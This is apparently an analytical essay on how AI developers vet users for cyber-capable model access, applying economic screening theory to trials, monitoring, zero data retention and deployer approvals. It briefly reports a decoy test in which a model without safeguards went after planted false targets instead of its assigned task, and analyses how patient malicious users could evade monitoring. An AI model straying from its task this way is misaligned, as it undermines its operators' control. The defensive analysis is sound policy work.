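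Providers can also take steps short of banning a user. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists warnings, suspension and termination among its enforcement actions, and reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure covers Anthropic's users in general and predates the current tiers, so it is weak evidence about vetted security teams. It also doesn't show how many of the banned users were malicious.

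OpenAI can restrict an account's access without closing the account. It trained Astra with a stricter setting, which it applies to accounts it considers higher risk. Under this setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally answer, and the monitoring systems take in more context. Under the admission rule, the developer can tolerate higher odds that a user is malicious when the account has less access.

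Legitimate users need some way to contest a mistake. Anthropic's approval letter includes a form for reporting wrongly blocked work, and Anthropic staff review the block. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's monitors checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action before continuing, but a task running through the API stops.

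Users can also lose access without being under suspicion. OpenAI gave existing individual members of Daybreak until 1 October to meet its new account-security requirements if they wanted to stay.

Withdrawing a user's access doesn't take back what he has already obtained, such as a working exploit. The benefit of monitoring to the developer therefore depends on how quickly somebody acts on a flag, as well as on how many malicious users it catches.

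### What zero data retention hides

Under zero data retention, real-time filters can still stop a request that is harmful by itself. But OpenAI's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). They can therefore miss a cyberattack made up of requests that each look like ordinary research, an example from The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A developer that keeps no data also has no record to consult after an incident.

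Many customers who want zero data retention have good reasons. Banks, hospitals and law firms are obliged to limit who sees their information, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many companies found it difficult to use models that required retention. A developer that insisted on retention would therefore exclude some of the organisations that most need help with defence.

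Anthropic has gradually relaxed its position on zero data retention. In April 2026, its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, stated that organisations with zero data retention weren't eligible. Since October, an organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use all the models in the programme without retention, but only for work on its own systems. The exemption affects only the storage and review of data, so the real-time filters stay on. Anthropic describes the exemption as temporary and may withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

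Both companies have also developed systems that look for patterns without showing the content to their own staff. Anthropic's is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and OpenAI's is called Private Safety Processing. By November, OpenAI required its system for any API project that combined GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

| Arrangement | Who holds the content | What automated systems can check | What the developer's staff can see |
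|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard retention | Anthropic or the cloud platform, for at least 30 days | Patterns across requests | Flagged content, through approved reviewers |
| Zero data retention | The developer keeps nothing | Each interaction separately | No content |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | Patterns across sessions and accounts | No content needed; flags go to the customer |
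| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form with the customer's keys | Patterns across related interactions | The category and severity of an alert |

Anthropic's system suits honest customers. If a thief or a disloyal employee misuses a bank's access, the bank wants to know, and its security staff can probably judge the activity better than Anthropic could. But if the customer is a front company, the warning goes to the people it is about. The system therefore depends on screening organisations well beforehand, which is less of a problem with large banks than it would be with an unknown testing firm.

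OpenAI's system gives the company a signal it can use to decide on enforcement, even against the customer's wishes. But staff who see only a category and a severity level can't tell a penetration test from a real attack. The customer can share the underlying content to support an appeal, and an honest customer often would. Refusing is some evidence against a customer, but weak evidence if the customer is a law firm that owes its clients confidentiality.

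Competition may limit how much logging OpenAI or Anthropic can require. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with the 30-day rule that Anthropic had introduced two months earlier. Customers who dislike logging can switch to whichever company requires less of it, and so can malicious users.

### A lower tier in the meantime

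While Anthropic reviews applications for its upper tiers, applicants can use any lower tier they qualify for, and members of Defense Access who apply for more keep their current access. Reviews for Red Team Access have been taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Applicants therefore often have some access for several weeks before Anthropic decides whether to grant more, and Anthropic normally stores what they do with it.

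This is a case of sequential access, though perhaps a weak one. In principle, the developer could use an applicant's conduct in the lower tier to decide whether to grant the higher one. But Anthropic's published requirements for Red Team Access are documents and attestations, and they don't include a clean record in Defense Access. An applicant can lose his access for bad conduct, but it is unclear whether good conduct counts in his favour.

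Even if reviewers look at the interim record, it may be hard to interpret. The safeguards in Defense Access block most offensive work. A criminal group that tries to develop exploits there will run into blocks, but so will an honest red team, which applied for the higher tier because its work kept getting blocked. The applicants who look most suspicious in the interim period may be the ones who most need the upgrade. To tell a red team from a criminal group, a reviewer would have to know whose systems each was working on.

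Some users cannot gain more access however well they behave. Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, and by late November OpenAI had stopped taking individual applications for Daybreak Red, although some individuals may still have access as an exception. After a year of impeccable behaviour under either programme, a freelance researcher would still have to join or found an organisation to become eligible for more.

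### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a developer upgrades only users who have a clean record after a trial. A clean record then multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by the share of malicious users who have one, divided by the share of legitimate users who do. Passing a check changes the odds in the same way.

If malicious users start attacking as soon as they get access, and monitoring catches 90% of them, 10% will have a clean record. If monitoring also wrongly flags 5% of legitimate users, a clean record cuts the odds that a user is malicious to 0.10/0.95, or about a tenth, of what they were before the trial, so the trial is as good as a second independent check.

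But a malicious user can choose when to attack. If he acts during the trial, he gains *w*. If he behaves well, he can act later with full access and gain *V*. Waiting has three disadvantages for him:

- He gets the gain later, and a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures how much less it is worth to him for that reason.
- Something may expose him during the trial even though he behaves well, such as an informer or a second look at his documents. The chance of this is *d*.
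- Posing as a legitimate user costs him *k*. (For menus, *k* stood for something else.)

He therefore waits if

δ(1 − *d*)*V* − *k* ≥ *w*.

With *w* = 2, *V* = 30, δ = 0.9, *d* = 0.2 and *k* = 5, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 30 − 5 = 16.6 to him, and acting now is worth only 2, so he and every other malicious user in his position wait. The trial exposes 20% of them. The other 80% finish with a clean record, as do 95% of legitimate users. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, so the developer learns very little from waiting for the whole trial and storing everybody's data.

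In the earlier example, this would improve the odds from about 1 in 9,500 to 1 in 11,300. That is enough to justify admission when the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, but only because the original check was almost good enough. If the harm were 20,000 times the benefit, the trial wouldn't change the decision.

The developer learns only a little, and all of it comes from *d*, because the malicious users who escape exposure have behaved exactly like legitimate ones. If nothing could expose malicious users during the trial, all of them would have a clean record, and a clean record would multiply the odds that a user is malicious by 1/0.95, or 1.05. The odds would rise slightly because false flags remove some legitimate users and none of the malicious ones. In general, a trial during which malicious users behave like legitimate ones helps only if the chance of exposing a malicious user is greater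 than the chance of wrongly flagging a legitimate one.

### Building credibility in order to spend it

Economists have studied this kind of patience for decades. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are unknown. In the main model, an adviser repeatedly learns a fact that matters for a decision and reports it, truthfully or not. Each time, the decision-maker acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. Some decisions are more important than others. The adviser is either a friend, who wants the same as the decision-maker and reports honestly, or an enemy, who wants the opposite.

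An enemy gains nothing from lying if nobody believes him, so he can benefit from telling the truth at first. Once he has enough credibility and an important decision comes up, he lies. The decision-maker then knows he is an enemy and never believes him again, so the enemy can benefit from lying only once. He lies when the gain exceeds the remaining value of his reputation.

A true report gives the decision-maker more reason to trust the adviser only if an enemy might have lied. If the decision is so unimportant that even an enemy would tell the truth about it, the report doesn't help tell a friend from an enemy. A developer has the same problem when malicious users wait until after a trial to misuse the model, because they behave like legitimate users during it.

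Sobel's theory also explains how people can sustain long-term arrangements without binding contracts, because those who mean well can earn trust by performing useful services. Even an enemy is useful to the decision-maker while he is still telling the truth. Similarly, a criminal group posing as defenders may report real flaws for several months, and the delay in its attack gives potential victims time to patch their systems. A trial can be worthwhile for this delay even if it doesn't reveal who is malicious.

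The main difference is that Sobel's decision-maker always discovers a lie, while a developer may never learn that a user has misused the model, especially if the attack takes place on someone else's network. A malicious user whose misuse goes undetected keeps his reputation and can exploit it again.

### Safe trials and revealing trials

Offering only capabilities that can do little damage limits the harm during a trial, but it also makes *w* small, so a malicious user has little reason to reveal himself. If the trial offers nothing he wants, even an impatient attacker won't attack during it.

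A more tempting trial would reveal more but also risk more harm. With the figures above, *w* would have to exceed 16.6, or 55% of what an attacker could gain from full access, before he preferred to act at once. If the harm he does is proportional to his gain, the developer would have to risk more than half of the harm it is trying to prevent to find out who is willing to cause it. Quick detection doesn't solve this easily, because an attacker who expects to be stopped halfway will count only half the gain, so the trial would have to be even more tempting.

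Decoys might tempt a malicious user without endangering anyone. OpenAI has tried them on its own models, placing false targets in a simulated test environment and watching whether a model went after them instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Such a test would be harder to interpret with people, because professional testers investigate odd-looking targets as part of their job, and a malicious user who knows that the developer uses decoys has another reason to behave well during the trial.

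A different approach is to expand access in small steps. Joel Watson studied this in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), where two partners decide over time how much is at stake between them. Either can betray the other at any moment, which ends the partnership. The higher the stakes, the more the traitor gains and the victim loses. Each partner knows his own type but not the other's. A high type prefers to keep cooperating with a partner who cooperates, while a low type is tempted to betray.

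Watson shows that two high types can sustain cooperation in the long run, however pessimistic they are about each other at first, if the stakes start small enough. Low types betray before the stakes reach their full level. In the 2002 paper, the partners commit to a schedule of stakes at the beginning. In the 1999 paper, they can renegotiate it later, so Watson looks for a schedule that they wouldn't want to change.

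The speed at which the stakes rise also matters, because a low type will put off his betrayal if he expects much more to be at stake soon. In the example, the malicious user waits because his potential gain jumps from 2 to 30 after a single trial. Suppose that the developer adds two intermediate steps, each lasting as long as the original trial, with the same exposure risk, discounting and cost of posing:

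| Step at which he acts | His gain at that step | What it is worth to him at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.72 × 9 − 5 = 1.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.52 × 20 − 8.6 = 1.8 |
| 4 (full access) | 30 | 0.37 × 30 − 11.2 = 0.0 |

(The factor of 0.72 for each step is δ(1 − *d*). The costs also build up, since he has to go on posing at every step.)

A malicious user's best choice is now to act at the first step, where he can do the least harm. If monitoring catches 90% of those who act, a clean record at this step again reduces the odds that a user is malicious to about a tenth of what they were. The developer has made the trial more informative without making it more dangerous, but legitimate users now need three trial periods to reach full access instead of one.

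This solution works less well for AI access than for the partnerships in Watson's model. Those partners notice a betrayal, while a developer has to detect misuse. The solution also requires small steps that are worth something to a malicious user, and such steps may not exist. A group that wants a particular piece of knowledge about a pathogen gains nothing from misusing general laboratory advice, so no schedule of harmless steps will tempt it to act early. The developer also has to choose the steps without knowing a malicious user's gains, discount factor or costs. With the same figures but a gain of 60 from full access, the malicious user would wait through all three steps.

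### Who can afford to wait

The best reply to this is that posing as a legitimate user takes time and money, so some attackers won't do it. Suppose a malicious user can gain nothing during a trial. He must then wait or give up, and he gives up if δ(1 − *d*)*V* is less than *k*. With the original figures, δ(1 − *d*)*V* is 21.6 and *k* is 5, so he waits. But for an impatient attacker with δ = 0.2 it is 4.8, so he gives up. This could be a petty criminal who needs money this month, or someone whose plan depends on a flaw that will soon be patched. An attacker with little money may also give up, because keeping up a presentable company for months is a much greater sacrifice for him. If his *k* is 25, he gives up even though he is patient.

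Some of the burdens described earlier raise *k*, especially those that last as long as the user's access, such as the device and network controls in Red Team Access. A longer trial increases the total cost, lowers δ, and gives more time for something to expose an impostor. However, *k* may be close to zero for a group that already runs a real testing business, because its legitimate work pays for the pose and gives it a convincing record.

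Monitoring after the upgrade also matters because *V* is what a malicious user expects to gain before someone stops him. If the developer could cut *V* from 30 to below 9.7, the original attacker would no longer find it worthwhile to wait. Rewarding a clean record with less monitoring would therefore be a mistake, because it would raise *V* for attackers who had behaved well to get the upgrade.

A trial can improve the odds considerably even if it only drives away the attackers who can't wait. Suppose half of the malicious users give up and the other half wait, again with a 20% chance of exposure. Only 40% of the original malicious users then finish with a clean record, and the odds fall to 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, times their original value.

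Expected harm probably falls by less than this, because the patient, well-funded attackers who remain are likely to be more dangerous than the ones who left. If each of them would do three times as much harm as an impatient one, the average harm per malicious user rises by half. Expected harm per legitimate user then falls by 37%, compared with a 58% fall in the odds.

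## When sequential access does better than a one-off menu

A trial makes legitimate users wait, so a developer needs a reason to prefer it to a good one-off menu. Economists have found several situations in which a sequence helps and one in which it adds nothing. Most of their models describe regulated firms or paying customers, so a developer needs to check that the assumptions fit an access programme before applying the results.

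### A fixed type and a binding promise

Suppose every user knows from the start whether he is legitimate or malicious, and this never changes. Suppose also that the developer can commit to its terms for the whole relationship and learns nothing about a user beyond what he chooses to reveal. Then the best long-term contract repeats the best one-off menu in every period.

This result comes from the theory of regulation. *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) studies a regulator that commits to a policy for as long as it oversees a firm, when only the firm knows its own costs and those costs can change. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) cites that paper for the finding that such a regulator should offer the same scheme twice if the firm's efficiency stays the same.

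In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm carries out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees what each project cost, but not how efficient the firm is or how hard its managers worked. Even if the regulator learns exactly how efficient the firm is from the first project, it does best if it promised beforehand not to use that knowledge. A firm that expected a tougher target after doing well in the first period would want compensation in advance, which would cost the regulator more than it gained from the tougher target.

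For the menus described earlier, the reason is simple arithmetic. If access lasts two years, a user of type *i* gains

*v_i*(*q*₁ + *δq*₂) − *c_i*(*t*₁ + *δt*₂),

where 1 and 2 stand for the years. Only the discounted totals of access and burden matter to him. The developer can therefore replace any two-year sequence with its average, offered in both years, and every user will value every option exactly as before. With *δ* = 0.9, for example, half access in the first year and full access in the second are together worth as much as 74% access in both. A malicious user who would have imitated a legitimate one through both steps will also choose the averaged tier.

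The arithmetic assumes that all users are equally patient. Suppose instead that *δ* is 0.9 for legitimate users and 0.2 for malicious ones, that full access is worth 10 and 30 to them as before, and that both feel burdens equally. If the developer imposes the burden now and grants access a year later, access is worth 9 to a legitimate user today and 6 to a malicious one. Legitimate users will then accept any burden between 6 and 9, and malicious users will refuse it. But this is still a one-off menu with a delay, because the developer could announce the burden and the wait on the first day and never look at anybody's conduct. It also fails if a legitimate user is impatient, as a hospital under attack would be.

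The result also assumes that a user's actions don't reveal what kind of user he is. The small steps in Watson's model don't contradict the result, because a victim of betrayal in that model learns what kind of partner he has.

### When the developer can't bind itself

Without commitment, a sequence can do worse than a repeated menu. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, consider a central planner who revises a factory's incentives after seeing how much it produced. Factories that expect a harder target after a good year produce less than they could. This ratchet effect also occurs outside planned economies. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock so as not to look too productive, and the 1983 version of the planning paper mentions a zealous typist who soon has too much work.

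In that version, a factory is either productive or unproductive, and the planner sets a scheme for one year at a time. A productive factory can hide by producing only what an unproductive one would. This costs it some profit now, but in the second year the planner offers it easier terms. There are three possible outcomes:

- If hiding costs less than the discounted gain even when every productive factory hides, they all hide, and the planner learns nothing.
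- If hiding costs more than the discounted gain even when low output fully convinces the planner, they all reveal themselves.
- In between, a productive factory hides with some probability.

A productive factory gains less from hiding when many others hide too, because a planner who knows this trusts low output less. The waiting condition for malicious users similarly weighs what a user gives up by hiding against what he gains. A malicious user hides by behaving well, which means giving up *w* + *k* in order to gain δ(1 − *d*)*V*.

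With only two types, full separation is possible if users care little enough about the future. Laffont and Tirole show that it becomes impossible when the firm's efficiency can take any value within a range. A firm can always pretend to be slightly less efficient than it is. For a small lie, the immediate loss grows roughly with the square of the lie, while the later gain grows in proportion to it. If the loss and the gain were both 1 for a lie of size 1, a firm telling a lie of size 0.1 would lose only 0.01 and gain 0.1. So whatever scheme the regulator offers in the first period, some firms will imitate others.

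Anthropic's discretion to narrow or withdraw access after policy violations resembles the lack of commitment in these models. But the ratchet effect also requires a user to expect worse treatment because he has made a good impression, and in an access programme a user who looks trustworthy usually keeps his access or gets more. Laffont and Tirole contrast their model with one by Holmström in which a worker competes for future jobs and tries to prove that he is efficient. Most users of an access programme resemble Holmström's worker. The developer still has trouble telling legitimate users from malicious ones, but this is because both try to look legitimate, not because the developer has discretion.

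New rules that apply to everyone don't produce a ratchet effect either. OpenAI's new account-security requirements made Daybreak membership more burdensome but gave no one a reason to hide anything.

The ratchet effect does seem to apply to bad news that only an honest user would volunteer. Suppose a testing firm learns that an employee strayed onto a network the client hadn't approved. Continued access is worth 100 to the firm. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that the developer discovers the incident and ends its access, so the expected loss is 20. If it reports the incident, it expects to lose access half the time, so the expected loss is 50, and it keeps quiet. (These figures are invented, as are those in the examples below.) If the developer had promised that reporting a first incident would lead only to closer logging, a loss of 10 to the firm, the firm would have reported it.

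The developer would then have to keep this promise even when a report makes removing the firm the better decision in that one case, as it may if the odds that the firm is malicious become too high under the admission rule. If the developer breaks the promise, other firms will stop reporting. The promise should cover only the reported incident, since otherwise a malicious user could confess to something small to avoid removal for something large.

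Baron and Besanko (1987), in *Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship*, study a limited promise of this sort. The regulator can still change its policy, but it must let the firm earn a non-negative profit given what the firm has revealed, and the firm agrees not to quit. They give an example in which both sides prefer this arrangement to anything possible without commitment. A developer could similarly promise that applicants who admit they don't qualify for an upper tier will keep the lower one, as Anthropic already lets applicants do while it reviews their applications. The developer can't make malicious users the same promise, because it wants them to have no access at all.

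Developers may also break commitments out of kindness. If a user has accepted for a few months a burden that exists only to keep malicious users away, the developer may conclude that he is legitimate, and both sides would be happy to drop the burden. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* describes this problem for an insurer and a firm. Renegotiating after the firm has revealed its situation helps both of them, but it weakens the incentives that made the firm reveal it. In the earlier example, a total burden of 6 reduced a malicious user's payoff by 30, just enough to keep him away. If he expects the developer to drop the burden after a quarter of the period, it reduces his payoff by only 7.5, so he applies.

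Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner who can commit can never do worse than one who can't, because he could commit to whatever he would have done anyway. They suggest that planners still don't commit because the promise may not be credible, a successor may ignore it, and a planner who expects new information would have to write down in advance how he will respond to every possible piece of it. The last problem is severe for AI developers. For example, OpenAI could hardly have specified in its August terms for Daybreak Red how it would treat the more dangerous model it added in November. It seems more realistic for developers to commit to rules on familiar matters, such as reported incidents and appeals, and keep their discretion over new capabilities.

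### Needs and accounts that change

Sequential access has a clearer advantage when users don't yet know what they will need. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 2000) studies buyers who sign a contract knowing only how likely they are to value the product highly. The seller offers a menu of contracts, each with an advance payment and a refund if the buyer decides not to use the product. Buyers reveal some information when they choose a contract and more when they decide whether to use the product. The seller must be able to commit to both steps.

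Suppose exploit development is worth 20 to an organisation in a year when the organisation needs it, and nothing otherwise. A hospital has a 10% chance of needing it and a testing firm has an 80% chance. If they have to choose at the start of the year whether to join a tier with a burden of 8, the hospital stays out because its expected benefit is only 2. The testing firm joins because its expected benefit is 16, which leaves an average net gain of 8.

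Now suppose each can qualify in advance at a burden of 1 and take on the burden of 8 only when the need arises. The hospital then gains 0.1 × 12 − 1 = 0.2 and the testing firm gains 0.8 × 12 − 1 = 8.6, so both are better off and take part. A fee of 9 with a refund of 8 for non-use would have the same effect, although a developer can't refund time spent on paperwork. The hospital also completes its checks before an emergency, and in nine years out of ten there is no active access for a thief to steal.

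Sequential access sorts legitimate users by their needs but does little about malicious ones. A criminal group knows from the start that it wants exploits, so it will behave like a testing firm that is unusually likely to need them. It can also invent the need. Courty and Li find that the best contract depends on how informative buyers' initial knowledge is. If a buyer knows everything at the start, it has nothing new to reveal later, and the problem becomes the one in the repetition result, where the buyer's type is fixed.

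Needs can also keep changing. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, measure how strongly a person's type today affects his types in later periods. The repeated menu is best when the type never changes. At the other extreme, each period's type is unrelated to the last. According to Laffont and Tirole, a regulator with full commitment can then reach the ideal outcome from the second period onwards, because the firm knew nothing about its later types when it signed the contract.

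Battaglini, in *Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers*, studies the intermediate case, in which a customer's taste may change from one period to the next. The seller at first restricts what some customers get, so that keener ones don't choose the cheaper option. Under general conditions, supply then converges to the efficient level, however persistent the tastes are. This gives a developer a reason to relax restrictions on legitimate users as their initial declarations become less informative. But it doesn't justify relaxing restrictions on users who might be malicious, because supply is efficient in this model when customers get what they value, and a malicious user's access is harmful however much he values it.

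When an account passes from honest to malicious use, however, the new user won't report the change voluntarily. Suppose the developer admits 18,981 legitimate users and 2 malicious ones, as in the earlier example, and 1 in 1,000 legitimate accounts falls into the wrong hands each year. After a year, about 19 such accounts would raise the ratio of malicious to legitimate users from 1 to 9,500 to about 1 to 900. About nine in ten malicious users would be people the entry check never examined.

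If a yearly re-check catches 90% of the stolen accounts, because a thief can't produce a live selfie that matches the passport, about 1.9 of them remain. The 2 original impostors pass again with the same documents. If every legitimate user also passes, that leaves 1 malicious user for about every 4,900 legitimate ones. A one-off menu can't catch the stolen accounts because the honest user chose from it before the theft.

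Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) stress in their survey, *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, that the models of changing types assume the designer can commit for the whole relationship. For example, a hospital will qualify in advance only if it expects the tier to exist, on similar terms, when the emergency comes.

### Evidence that users don't control

Later evidence may expose a malicious user even if he never changes and always behaves well. The client he named may say it has never heard of him, the police may seize a partner's computer, or a better classifier may find a pattern in old logs. Bergemann and Välimäki note that a designer can use such signals to make people more truthful now.

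Suppose later evidence has a 20% chance of contradicting a malicious applicant's statements and a 1% chance of mistakenly contradicting a legitimate applicant's. The developer asks for a deposit of 150 and keeps it if a contradiction turns up. This costs a malicious user 30 on average, as much as he gains from access, so he stays away. It costs a legitimate user an average of 1.5 out of his gain of 10. The deposit works even though both types care equally about money, because the evidence is more likely to contradict a malicious applicant.

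However, few volunteers or small firms could deposit 15 times what access is worth to them, and a developer might struggle to convince them that it would judge contradictions fairly. A developer that can't take deposits can use the same evidence to decide which users to promote after a trial.

Suppose the developer promotes only unflagged users from the earlier pool of 18,981 legitimate and 2 malicious users. Monitoring wrongly flags 949 legitimate users, as before, so 18,032 are promoted. If the malicious users are impatient, they misuse the model during the trial, and monitoring exposes 80% of them. On average, 0.4 malicious users are then promoted, or about 1 for every 45,000 legitimate users. If they are patient and face the earlier 20% chance of exposure, the average rises to 1.6, or about 1 for every 11,300.

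To compare this with giving everyone full access at once, the developer also has to count the losses from the trial. Suppose each promoted user loses 10% of the benefit *B* by waiting, and wrongly flagged users get nothing. Legitimate users then lose 2,752*B*, of which 949*B* comes from wrong flags and 1,803*B* from delay. Suppose also that each impatient attacker does damage equal to 5% of *H* during the trial, whether or not anyone catches him, and that patient attackers do none. The table gives the net benefit in multiples of *B*. Refusing everyone would give 0.

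| *H*/*B* | Full access at once | Trial with impatient attackers | Trial with patient attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,981 | 15,729 | 14,629 |
| 5,000 | 8,981 | 13,729 | 8,229 |
| 10,000 | −1,019 | 11,229 | 229 |
| 20,000 | −21,019 | 6,229 | −15,771 |

When the harm a malicious user does (*H*) is 1,000 times the good a legitimate one does (*B*), the trial isn't worth the delay against either kind of attacker. It is the best of the three options when *H*/*B* is between about 1,800 and 32,500 for impatient attackers, but only between about 6,900 and 10,100 for patient ones. Giving full access at once is best below each range, and refusing everybody is best above it. If waiting reduced legitimate users' benefit by 20% instead of 10%, the trial would never be the best option against patient attackers.

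The developer won't know how patient its attackers are, but it may have a better idea of its alternatives to the trial. The second independent check described earlier would leave 0.2 malicious users among the same 18,032 legitimate ones, without any delay. When *H*/*B* is 10,000, its net benefit is 16,032*B*, which beats the trial against either kind of attacker. But if the malicious users who passed the first check nearly always pass the second, 1.9 of them remain and the net result is −968*B*. The trial is then better, even against patient attackers. The trial is therefore most useful where it produces evidence that applicants couldn't have prepared along with their documents.

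A developer that granted full access on the first day and kept monitoring would still get some of this evidence. The trial lets the developer get it before the user can do the most harm.

### Harm that removal can't undo

Removing a user prevents only the harm he hasn't done yet. Suppose that malicious users have full access and start misusing it immediately, that monitoring exposes 80% of them, and that a share *r* of the harm happens before the developer removes them. The average harm per malicious user is then

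*H* × (0.2 + 0.8*r*).

A ransomware group that attacks one company after another might have done a tenth of its damage by the time the developer cuts it off, which makes the average harm 28% of *H*. With *H* at 20,000 times *B*, the 2 malicious users would do 11,200*B* in harm. The 18,032 legitimate users who are not wrongly flagged produce more benefit than that, so the developer can admit everyone and learn about users from how they use the model. In biology, a single answer might give an attacker the last piece of dangerous knowledge they need, so *r* could be 1, and monitoring would then prevent none of the 40,000*B* in harm.

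A check before access works equally well in both fields. If it lets in 0.2 malicious users on average, they do at most 4,000*B* in harm, whether *r* is a tenth or 1. Evidence that the developer can get before granting access is therefore more valuable when harm is irreversible. When removing users stops most of the harm, the developer can learn from how they use the model while allowing relatively little harm.

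Waiting before an irreversible decision makes sense only if new information arrives in the meantime. Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate this with a single object that will be permanently given to one of two people. The first person's value for it is already known. The second will learn next period whether it is worth 1 or 0 to her. If the first person values it at 0.6 and the second has a 50% chance of valuing it at 1, waiting gives an average value of 0.8 next period. With a discount factor of *δ* = 0.9, this is worth 0.72 today, so it's better to wait. With *δ* = 0.7, it is worth only 0.56, so the object should go to the first person immediately.

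It may be sensible for a developer to postpone its decision on a laboratory's application for dangerous biological knowledge if a reference or a site visit is due next month. If the developer will have the same paperwork then, the delay only holds up the laboratory.

### A limited test before wider release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, preprint) models a closely related problem, but the hidden information belongs to AI developers instead of users. In the model, a regulator is deciding whether the public should have a new AI system. Nobody knows how harmful it will be. Developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society, but the regulator can't observe how optimistic each one is.

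Taxes don't solve the problem in this model. If developers have to pay for the damage after it happens, the optimistic ones expect to pay little, so they release too much. A tax set in advance could correct for each developer's optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic each one was, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can achieve the best outcome, as judged by society's beliefs, with two decisions. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator permits full release at once. Otherwise it allows a test with a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws the system based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, because every developer would want a test at least as large as the permitted one and so will test up to the limit.

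The limit depends on how much the information is worth compared with the harm that each extra test user is expected to cause. In the model, a test with *μ* users produces information with probability (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number that guarantees a result and *α*, below 1, sets how quickly the chance rises. Writing *Λ* for the ratio of the information's value to the expected net cost of another test user, and *N* for the whole population, the best test size is

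*μ* = *κ*(*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*. With *N* = 10,000, *κ* = 1,000, *α* = 0.5 and *Λ* = 0.1, the regulator should allow 250 test users, who have a 50% chance of producing an answer. If *Λ* is half as large, it should allow only about 63, with a 25% chance. Greater expected harm therefore calls for a much smaller test, even though the test is also less likely to reveal anything.

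If the first release can't be reversed, the test loses its purpose. The regulator then compares expected benefit with expected harm at the start and either permits or forbids the system. This is essentially the admission rule applied to a whole system instead of one applicant.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of a restricted release that produces information about risk. The comparison fits what Anthropic could learn about the Mythos model better than what it could learn about users. In the paper's model, the test produces public information that neither side had before and does not distinguish between developers. An access programme has to find out something that users already know and may want to hide. A test with carefully chosen companies might also make a general release look safer than it would be, since harm in the paper's model depends on how many people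 use the system and not on who they are.

No published economic model seems to deal directly with the users of AI access programmes, though a wider search might find one. Guerreiro and colleagues review recent work on adaptive regulatory sandboxes (supervised tests with limited numbers of users), algorithm audits, disclosure rules and liability for catastrophes, but none of the papers they describe is about screening vetted users. Bergemann, Koh and Morris model AI agents that hide their abilities, which is a different problem. A direct model would need to include malicious users who know their intentions from the start, honest accounts that can change hands, misuse that the developer may never notice, and harm that removing a user only partly prevents. The results above each deal with only one or two of these conditions, and may not hold when all four occur together.

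## Deployers, platforms and shared accounts

The screening approaches above assume that the developer screens the person who will use the model. When a company applies, the developer screens the company, which then decides which employees get access. The company may also want to use the model on behalf of clients, who haven't applied for access. A company that uses a developer's model to provide a service or product to others is called a deployer.

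### Work for customers

By default, Anthropic's approval covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus bug hunting that it does independently. To do security work for customers, the organisation needs a second approval, and a separate one for each service or product. Even a penetration-testing firm with Red Team Access can't use it for clients until Anthropic approves that service. Anthropic sorts these uses into three types:

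| Type | Who directs the model | What customers receive | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The deployer's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | The deployer's software | The product's results, but not the model's raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | The customer, for example by writing prompts | Possibly anything the model produces | Not yet open |

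Whether screening the deployer is enough depends on whether its customers can direct the model or see its raw output. If customers can write their own prompts, the deployer only passes messages along, and checking its certificates and registration number reveals nothing about who is sending them. Raw output matters because a model may write a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, while a customer fixing the flaw usually needs only a description and a patch.

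Customers of a managed service still have some influence, because they choose what to have tested. A deployer that scans whatever code its customers upload may end up listing the weak points of somebody else's software. The finished work can also be harmful, because a good penetration-test report explains how the testers got in. A managed service is therefore only as safe as its staff's judgement about who the customer is and whether they own the target. Applicants have to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a company officer who signs off on it.

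Users of third-party platforms that run on Claude may well write prompts themselves, but they can get Defense Access or Red Team Access only by applying to Anthropic through a link from the platform. Anthropic therefore either vets the people who direct the model or approves an arrangement in which unvetted people can't direct it. For the same reason, a company that relies on outside testers can't apply on their behalf, and the testing firm has to apply itself.

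If Anthropic restricted what vetted organisations can share too tightly, defenders elsewhere could miss warnings they need. For example, a bank that finds a flaw in widely used software needs to be able to warn other banks. In May, Anthropic revised its earlier position to let Mythos users share information about threats with others who might be exposed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

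### OpenAI's partners

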